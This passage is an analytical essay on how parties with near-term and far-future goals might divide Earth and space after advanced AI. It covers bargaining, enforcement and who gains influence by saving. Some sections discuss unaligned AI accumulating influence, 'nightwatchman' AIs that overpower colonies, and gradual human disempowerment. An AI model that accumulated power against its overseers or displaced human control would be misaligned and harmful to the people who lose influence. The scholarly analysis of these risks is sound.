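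Near-focused people may also disagree about what life on Earth should be like. One reader asked Nardo whether anyone who wanted to live forever, or to have a mechanical body, would have to leave Earth. Nardo thought a bargain might well require it, unless the more traditional neighbours didn't mind. Such a rule would be bad for the daughter if she wanted her mother to live for centuries in the house she has always lived in.

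Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discusses a harder conflict, between people who want to preserve wild nature as it is and people who see it as a place of mass suffering. If each side has an even chance of winning complete control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. Tomasik suggests that they get rid of 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the nature lovers care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals that don't suffer. If each side values this compromise at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

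The figure of 60 is plausible for nature lovers who mainly want a variety of species and some majestic animals. But the owner who loves her forest as it is might think that a forest with robot deer and few of its insects is hardly hers. If she values the compromise at 20, she would rather take her chances.

Nardo replies that people who want to end wild-animal suffering usually care about suffering everywhere, so distant galaxies matter much more to them than Earth does. They might leave Earth's wildlife alone if everyone else agreed never to spread wildlife to other planets. Nardo has no good answer for someone who cares only about ending suffering on Earth, but thinks such people are rare.

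### Objecting from a distance

Nardo's formulas assume that neither side minds what the other does with its region. Suppose instead that the near side loses 99 units of benefit if the far side uses all the distant resources, and proportionately less if it uses only some. An even split and complete specialisation are then each worth 1 unit to the near side, so it gains nothing by specialising.

A different division still helps both sides. If the near side takes the whole near region and keeps a quarter of the distant resources empty, it gets 26 and the far side gets 75. The far side then loses a quarter of the galaxies it could have had, which is a large loss to accept because of the near side's disapproval.

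Changing what happens in space may require a much smaller sacrifice. A party that wants happy lives loses little by promising not to create miserable ones. Tomasik, speaking for himself, offers a similar trade. He has serious reservations about settling space but is willing to let others do it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will keep safeguards against suffering.

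Nardo also suggests barriers that stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones, so that people on Earth can keep finding meaning in ordinary life. This would help people who are troubled by hearing about distant galaxies full of strange minds, but not those who think it is wrong to create such minds even if no one on Earth hears about them.

### Wanting more after getting enough

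The bargain works best while near-focused people have limited wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this may not last. Someone who has a comfortable life, a safe family and a protected forest may start spending on things she always wants more of. She might want copies of her village on a million planets, or more galaxies than her neighbour has.

In Nardo's example, suppose the near side comes to care as much about distant resources as about near ones, so that its benefit is 100(1 − x) + 100(1 − y). An even split and complete specialisation now both give it 100. From the even split, it could still trade a quarter of the distant region for the other half of the near one, which would raise its benefit to 125 and the far side's to 75. But the two sides together gain only half as much as before, and the far side also wants every distant galaxy that the near side keeps.

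Nardo gives two reasons why rivalry over status might not extend to claiming resources in space. People display wealth through the price of what they own rather than its mass, and a house on Earth could cost more than a remote galaxy. Also, two rivals who both claim galaxies keep the same ranking as before, so they have a reason to agree not to claim them.

Instructions to AI could cause the same trouble even if what people want doesn't change. An owner who tells her AI to make as much money as possible gives it a reason to claim distant galaxies, although she has no use for them. If she wants the bargain, she has to tell her AI when to stop acquiring more.

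### Parties with little to trade

The even split in Nardo's example gives the near side a strong starting position. Suppose it would hold only 2 per cent of each region without a deal. Its benefit would then be about 2, and the far side's about 99. Specialising would still give each side 100, so the far side would gain slightly by agreeing.

The far side stops gaining if the near side's holding is below about 1 per cent. With half of 1 per cent, the near side could trade its claim to the distant region for just under half of the near one. If it holds nothing, it has nothing to trade. The forest itself has no bargaining power, and neither does the owner's mother if she has no money and no AI.

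Tomasik accepts that people may dislike bargains that depend on power, but sees no alternative. A compromise has to give each party about what it could expect from continuing to fight, or a strong party will refuse.

The forum post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to one version of this, the scenario in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over space, and some people buy other people's galaxies. This creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by the standards of 2026. A near-focused person who sells her galaxies may get exactly what she wants, but her descendants will inherit none, even if they turn out to want them.

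### A deal before expansion or a favour afterwards

Suppose that without a deal one side will eventually take everything, and that the near side has a 10 per cent chance of winning. In Nardo's example, the near side's expected benefit is then about 10 and the far side's is about 91. A deal in which each side specialises guarantees each of them 100. The far side gains from the deal as long as its chance of winning without one is below about 99 per cent.

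Once the far side has won, it has a benefit of 101, and handing over the near region would reduce that to 100. The loss would be tiny, but the near side has nothing left to offer in return. The forest then depends on the winner's kindness, as it would with an AI that cared only slightly about Earth.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar point about the United States and China. Suppose each now has 10 units of resources and an even chance of ending up with either 10,000 units or 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would guarantee each 5,000. Both would accept an equal share as long as neither thought its chance of winning was above about 92 per cent. The expected gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer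 who will win, because there is less risk left to insure against.

Near-focused and far-focused people are well suited to insuring each other. In another of Forethought's examples, Beth agrees to pay Bill if private owners can claim resources in space by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they can't. Bill wants as many of those resources as possible, and the deal gives him more of them on average. Beth gives up part of a fortune she would have little use for, and in return she is less likely to end up poor.

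However, the far side needs near resources most at the beginning, while nearly all industry is on Earth. Suppose its benefit during that period is 60x + 100y, where x and y are its shares of the near and far regions. If the near side would hold a tenth of each region without a deal, the far side would have 144 units. Trading its share of the near region for all of the far region would leave it with only 100, so it would refuse. The two sides could instead agree that the far side may use Earth's factories and launch sites until it has replacements elsewhere, but must leave the forest and the people alone from the start.

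They could also divide everything by time alone. Nardo considers giving the first million years everywhere to ordinary human life and all later time to far-focused goals. That would protect the owner's mother and neighbours, but Nardo objects that someone would eventually convert the people then alive, and every holy site, into something else. Reversing the order would be worse for the daughter, because if the side with far-focused goals used Earth first and returned it a thousand years later, her mother would be dead.

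A party that expects to grow stronger has a reason not to settle early. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering shouldn't give up its claims for little now, because it could become much larger. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to accept a takeover bid. But holding out can be a mistake. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was less than that.

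The forest's owner is probably in the opposite position. If her rivals spend less than she does on protecting people and places, her relative power will shrink every year, so she should settle sooner. But if she settles before she has worked out what she wants, she might sell her share of the galaxies and later wish she had kept a few thousand of them.

### Keeping the promise

The two sides make their concessions at different times. The near side makes its concession at the start by not sending out its own probes, and it can't reverse this once the far side has taken the galaxies. The far side has to leave the near region alone for as long as anyone lives there, so it could take the galaxies and then break its word. Nardo considers the claim that the division will last the least probable of the four premises.

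A party that can take everything has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that rivals could instead grow at the same pace, watching each other closely and retaliating against small violations before anyone gains a decisive lead. Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections for this kind of monitoring, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. But the forest's owner made the deal so that she wouldn't have to keep up with a rival that only wants to expand. If she must match its growth to enforce the deal, she has to compete anyway, and may have to replace her forest with power stations.

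She could also rely on a strong defence, if defence beats attack in space, or on AI systems that enforce the agreement even against whoever built them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI able to overpower the colony the probe founds. This "nightwatchman" would stop colonists from seizing other people's territory and from launching any probe without a copy of itself on board, so no colony could send a fleet back to take Earth.

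Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules might last forever, a flaw shared by every copy could put all the colonies at risk, and the surveillance would have to be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

A promise to stay away is much easier to check than a promise about what people do at home. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will have kept his side of the deal the whole time. A near-focused person who accepts the division only if nobody creates misery in distant galaxies has the same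 problem.

Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first probes leave, while everyone can still talk quickly and check on one another. The parties could assign each other different regions, or they could load every probe with the same agreed compromise, which would make it harder to cheat by grabbing extra territory. He doubts that either plan would last forever, since the AI systems carrying out the agreement would have to keep their goals for billions of years.

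### What separate territories miss

When territory is divided, each owner can do as she likes with her part, and everyone may end up worse off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations.

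Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much as simulations of herself, so she is a thousand times better off. Exchanging territory could not achieve this, because the gain comes from changing what everyone does with the territory they already have.

The same reasoning could protect the forest. Suppose keeping Earth safe required giving up the resources of a whole galaxy, and each of the million owners cared enough to contribute a hundred-thousandth of her own galaxy. No owner would give up enough alone, but together they would be willing to contribute ten galaxies' worth, ten times what is needed. A near-focused party with nothing to trade could survive because of this kind of weak but widespread concern.

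Each owner would rather let the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If only 90 per cent of owners must sign, many will hope that enough others do. An owner might even alter her own values so that she no longer cares about Earth and nobody can expect her to contribute. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor haven't found a voluntary scheme that reliably solves this problem, and currently favour a government that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. Such a government would be impossible if there were millions of independent territories with no common government.

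The thousandfold gain also depends on owners moving all their spending to a shared good once a deal makes it cheap enough. People today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity when they learn that some charities do far more good than they had thought. If galaxy owners behave the same way, each will set aside a fixed share for causes like Earth's forests, and coordination won't increase that share.

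## Which owners of obedient AI gain influence

Even if every AI obeys perfectly and never changes its owner's goals, some owners will grow richer than others, and those who save the most have an advantage. Over time the world will come to reflect what the savers want. For example, when people own galaxies, they will set something aside for Earth's forests only if people who care about forests are still among the owners.

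### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano compares two stories of how the future might go well. In one, ordinary people who mostly want good lives for themselves bargain with one another and build a world that is good to live in. In the other, people with altruistic goals use their influence to improve the world. Christiano trusts the second story more because, as described earlier, he argues that competition selects for patience rather than selfishness. In politics, for example, people who care what government will look like in a hundred years use their influence on that rather than on this year's disputes.

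Patience is not the same as unselfishness, though. People who want to change the near future lose influence whether they want to benefit themselves or others. The daughter who pays for her mother's nursing falls as far behind as someone who spends the same money on holidays. A selfish person who expects to live for a million years has good reason to save, while someone who wants to end a famine this year does not.

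Christiano is fairly optimistic about what people would want if only their long-term wishes counted. People tend to be more public-spirited when they think about the far future. He expects a successful bargain among everyone's long-term interests to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. He treats special concern for one's family or nation as a modest distortion of concern for people in general. That may describe an owner who wants her nation's descendants to flourish, but not one who wants her present neighbours to flourish, because nobody born later can take their place.

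### Why patient groups don't already own everything

Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming* (2018) makes a similar prediction. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring those who can plan further ahead, until the most powerful actors care about the distant future and plan for it well. He calls the day when this begins "Long View Day" and thinks it would be one of the most important dates in history.

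If patience is a large advantage, patient groups should already own most of the world. Hanson considers this problem in the preceding post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. Returns on investment have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so groups could have bought influence in the distant future cheaply, but few seem to have done so.

Hanson offers three explanations. Children carry half of each parent's genes, so evolution may have led people to value a benefit to their children about half as much as one to themselves, which would amount to a discount of between 2 and 3 per cent a year. Alternatively, people may be so bad at long-term planning that groups learned not to trust such plans or leave large savings where someone could steal or mismanage them. Hanson leans towards the third explanation, that cultures have learned to act for the long term in a few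 areas, such as winning religious converts, but have not yet found a general method for doing so. A commenter thought ageing was a simpler explanation, since people have little reason to save for their old age.

A value-stable AI would remove most of these obstacles. It would not age or have children, it could plan better than people do, and an obedient one would not steal the savings. So although patient groups have not taken over so far, that is only weak evidence about what would happen once many people own such systems.

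Hanson worries that the people who run organisations will keep planning only for the short term. As one remedy, he considers freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting competition select the ones that plan best. He admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people "gives me pause", but fears that the alternative is a future that everyone neglects. An obedient AI could plan for centuries while staying under its owner's control, but it would have reason to do so only if its owner wanted something centuries from now.

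Caring about the distant future isn't enough to gain influence over it. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson complains that people who claim to take long views mostly debate what they collectively want and give little attention to constraints.

### One per cent against ninety-nine

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers what happens if people care less about the long term than an unaligned AI does. To see how large the effect could be, suppose the AI holds 1 per cent of all resources and saves everything, while people hold 99 per cent and save a tenth of it. People have 9.9 units left to the AI's 1, so the AI's share of later influence is

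1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent

The arithmetic is the same for a human saver with an obedient AI. The table shows how the result changes with the amount everyone else saves, assuming all savings grow at the same rate.

| Share of their resources that the other 99 per cent save | The full saver's later influence |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |
| A thousandth | 91% |

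If the majority spends nine tenths of its wealth and saves the rest, its share falls from 99 per cent to about 91, an expansion tax of 8 per cent. The tax is small because almost everyone spends at the same rate and so keeps pace with most others. An owner with a tiny fortune who spent nine tenths of it while everyone else saved would lose about 90 per cent of their share.

Christiano calls the saver's gain a one-time advantage. He suggests thinking of each person as a mixture of short-term and long-term preferences. The person spends the share of resources that goes to the short-term preferences, then saves the rest as fully as the AI does.

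But people may keep forming new short-term wishes. By the time the daughter's mother dies, the daughter may have children to look after and new neighbours. If the majority spends nine tenths of its remaining wealth a second time, the AI's share rises to 50 per cent, and after a third time it reaches 91 per cent. So the advantage is limited to one round only if people eventually stop finding new things to spend on, or decide early how much to set aside and never touch it.

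Dai thought Christiano's answer was too glib even if the loss happens only once. On reflection, people might wish they had given their long-term preferences much more weight, in which case a one-time mistake could lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. He is particularly concerned that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would do more harm than dropping out of the competition.

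The severity of Dai's problem depends on how much people save. If they save a tenth, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might regret losing 8 per cent of them, but humans would still control most of the future. If they save a hundredth, humans would lose half of the future. An owner who cares only about people alive today, and still feels that way after careful thought, has lost nothing she wanted.

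### Taxing savers

Christiano adds that a majority might recover its lost share by taxing savers. If people save only a tenth, as in the calculation above, the majority would have to take about 89 per cent of the AI's savings, and save all the proceeds, to bring the AI's share back down from 9 per cent to 1. If it spent the proceeds instead, it would have to take 90 per cent.

Trammell points out that a flat tax on spending wouldn't stop wealth from becoming concentrated, because it doesn't discourage saving. A tax that rises with spending would fall on the biggest spenders, but savers could delay spending until the rate was low, and an AI with a billion-year plan can wait longer than any government has lasted. Trammell therefore favours taxing capital itself, and especially large inheritances, since people care less about what they leave to their heirs. But an AI that never dies may never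 pass on its owner's fortune, in which case an inheritance tax would never apply.

Savers can also move their money. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes a year. The country that attracts the most capital might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

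A successful tax would change who gains influence, but it might not help the forest. Trammell thinks that if governments managed to cap inequality, the future could belong to the people with the most children. The tax would also fall as heavily on a patient utilitarian as on an unaligned AI.

### Who has something to save

Patience doesn't help someone who owns nothing. By Trammell's figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth. Ordinary houses aren't used to make robots or computers, so Trammell expects them to gain little from automation. Someone too attached to her home to sell it can't move that money into faster-growing investments.

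Trammell expects that the people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves to continuing will eventually own a fully automated economy. The right amount of risk is roughly that given by the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. For example, someone offered repeated even-money bets with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake 20 per cent of her wealth each time. Staking everything would soon bankrupt her, while staking very little would make her wealth grow more slowly. The daughter can follow this rule with most of her fortune, but she probably has to keep the money for nursing in safer investments that earn less.

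Trammell expects AI to make it easier for families to commit to saving. His co-author, Dwarkesh Patel, describes the likely result as the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

### Patient people with terrible aims

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, criticises Christiano's argument using an equation from evolutionary game theory:

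rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

Suppose 1 per cent of people care about the long-term future and have values like Christiano's. If their growth rate is 1.5 and everyone else's is 1, they make up about 60 per cent of the population after ten units of time. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists, who also care about the long-term future. They start at 0.2 per cent but have a growth rate of 1.8. The first group now peaks at just over 20 per cent and then shrinks. After fifteen units of time, it makes up about 5 per cent of the population and the fanatics make up 94 per cent.

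The growth rates are invented, and Crawford thinks it rather implausible that any fanatical movement would always grow faster than everyone else. Such movements tend to spread in times of fear and crisis. In another of Crawford's examples, fanatical groups take turns growing quickly, and a group that grows steadily overtakes them all. Obedient AI could make this less reassuring, because a movement's AI could keep investing for the movement's goals long after most of the human supporters had lost interest.

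If influence comes from investment instead of converts, a patient fanatic and a patient utilitarian would both save everything and earn the same returns, so their relative influence would depend on what each started with. A fanatical movement that must hold one holy city would have a harder time, because it has to defend the city throughout the competition, much as an owner who wants to keep a particular forest has to defend it.

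Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future will always have more influence over it. They have reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because the stakes are high and they may be wrong about the consequences or their own values. Someone with short-term aims may act without hesitating. Crawford's example is President Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had large long-term effects whether or not Trump cared about them.

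This is a stronger objection to irreversible actions than to saving. An owner who is unsure what she wants can still tell her AI to invest and decide later. But she can't undo what others destroy in the meantime. A neighbour who sells woodland to a quarry to pay this year's bills may shape the valley's next thousand years more than any patient investor does.

### How much of what people want can wait

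How much influence moves to savers depends on how many of people's wishes can wait. Researchers have studied part of this question by asking people to compare lives saved now with lives saved later.

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports surveys of 3,000 households. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. *Discounting human lives*, in *Resources*, describes the method used with about 1,000 Maryland households in November and December 1990. Interviewers told each household by telephone that the government could afford only one of two pollution programmes, one that would save lives today and another that would save a different number in the future. The researchers inferred from the answers how many future lives people considered equal to one life now.

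These answers are equivalent to discounting lives by about 7.4 per cent a year for the first 25 years and by about 2.7 per cent a year after that. Even so, the median respondent might want an AI to wait. Suppose saving a life always costs the same. If money grows at 10 per cent a year, it will save about 12 times as many people after 25 years, more than the six required. At 5 per cent it will save only 3.5 times as many by then, but 148 times as many after a century, more than the 45 required.

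The calculation works only because the people in the question are strangers. The daughter would not let her mother die to save 12 strangers in 25 years, or 148 in a century. The survey therefore measures how people compare groups of strangers at different dates, and is little guide to how much they would give up for the people they love. Cropper and colleagues also found that respondents cared less about saving older people than younger ones, so the daughter can't count on strangers to put her mother first.

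In *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, Frederick (2003) surveyed 401 people and found that how they valued present lives against future ones depended heavily on how he asked. He compared seven methods, including asking people to choose between two programmes, to rate programmes, and to state how many future lives would match a given number of present ones. In many versions, people showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Frederick thinks the wording can bring some considerations to mind and hide others, such as whether a programme will actually save anybody in a hundred years. He also suspects that offering a choice between a few lives now and more lives later hints that people ought to discount the later ones, since there would otherwise seem to be no reason to ask.

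The study had only 401 people and many versions, so each result rests on a fairly small group. It is still a good reason not to treat six for one as a stable fact about what people value. Many of those who seem impatient may doubt that the later programme would work. If so, they might agree to wait if they trusted the AI handling it.

Recent polling on space doesn't help much either. Fehler, Hornuf and Vrankar surveyed more than 2,000 people in the nine countries with the largest space budgets (TU Dresden, *Publication in Acta Astronautica*, 2025). People in fast-growing space nations such as China and India preferred prestigious crewed missions, while those in Europe and the United States tended to prefer cheaper robotic ones. These opinions about present and future space programmes don't show how many people want a galaxy, or what they would give up now to get one. The saving rate of a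 tenth used in the calculation above is therefore only an assumption.

### When every AI obeys and the balance still shifts

Three owners each start with 100 units and earn 10 per cent a year. The first wants happy lives and spends nothing until the end. The second, the daughter, spends 1 unit a year on care and invests the rest. The third spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year on her neighbours and her village. By the earlier growth formulas, their shares of their combined wealth change as follows.

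| Owner | At the start | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing | 33% | 44% | 52% |
| Spends 1 unit a year | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| Spends 1% of wealth a year | 33% | 16% | 0.4% |

The balance also shifts within the daughter's own fortune. At the start, she has to set aside a tenth for care. After a century, that money is less than 0.001 per cent of what she owns, and her AI is investing almost everything else for her other goals. As Crawford notes, one person can have both short-term and long-term values, and Christiano expects the long-term ones to gain influence.

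*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that societies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies earn money by making things that ordinary people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people. The paper says that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI does what it was told, so making individual AIs obedient isn't enough.

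Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little power in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains people rely on.

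Losing relative power would do little harm to an owner with satiable values. The daughter can still pay the nurses even if her care fund is a tiny fraction of the economy. The forest's owner is less secure, because she relies on laws that limit what her neighbours do with their land and their power stations. If her side's share of wealth shrinks every decade, it may eventually lose the ability to keep those laws in force.

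Taxing savers could reduce people's influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on money the state collects from AI companies, they will depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The tax might keep wealth from concentrating among savers and still leave the forest's owner with less say over what happens to her forest.

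### Reasons to doubt the shift

The forest's owner has an AI as capable as anyone else's, and it can foresee this trend. While she still has a large share, it could buy the land around the forest, campaign for legal protection, and bargain with owners who want distant galaxies. The shift will hurt her only if something stops many such owners from acting in time. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could do this, because businesses that replace people will gain money and use it to influence politics and culture. They describe a plausible way this could happen but don't show that it will.

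*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that such accounts assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A slow loss of power would give people many chances to interrupt it, though they would have to notice early enough and agree on what to do.

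Trammell thinks democracy could survive full automation. Redistribution should be politically easier when governments no longer need to reward hard work and most large fortunes are inherited. He also suggests that people could keep some power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needs their labour. A reader objected that the obvious example, engineered diseases, threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep the human population small and closely watched. The objection seems right about disease, so Trammell's case depends mainly on voters acting while they still have power.

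Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between many parties, or a large advantage for defenders. Someone who thinks the future will escape competition needs to be confident that at least one of them will happen. Suppose a world government has a 40 per cent chance, strong agreements have a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and defence has a 50 per cent chance of being much easier than attack if both of those fail. The chance that none of them happens is then

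0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18 per cent

Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. The forest's owner would do best if defenders had a large advantage, because she could then ignore richer rivals without needing their consent. A world government or a set of agreements would help her only if whoever wrote the rules cared about her forest.
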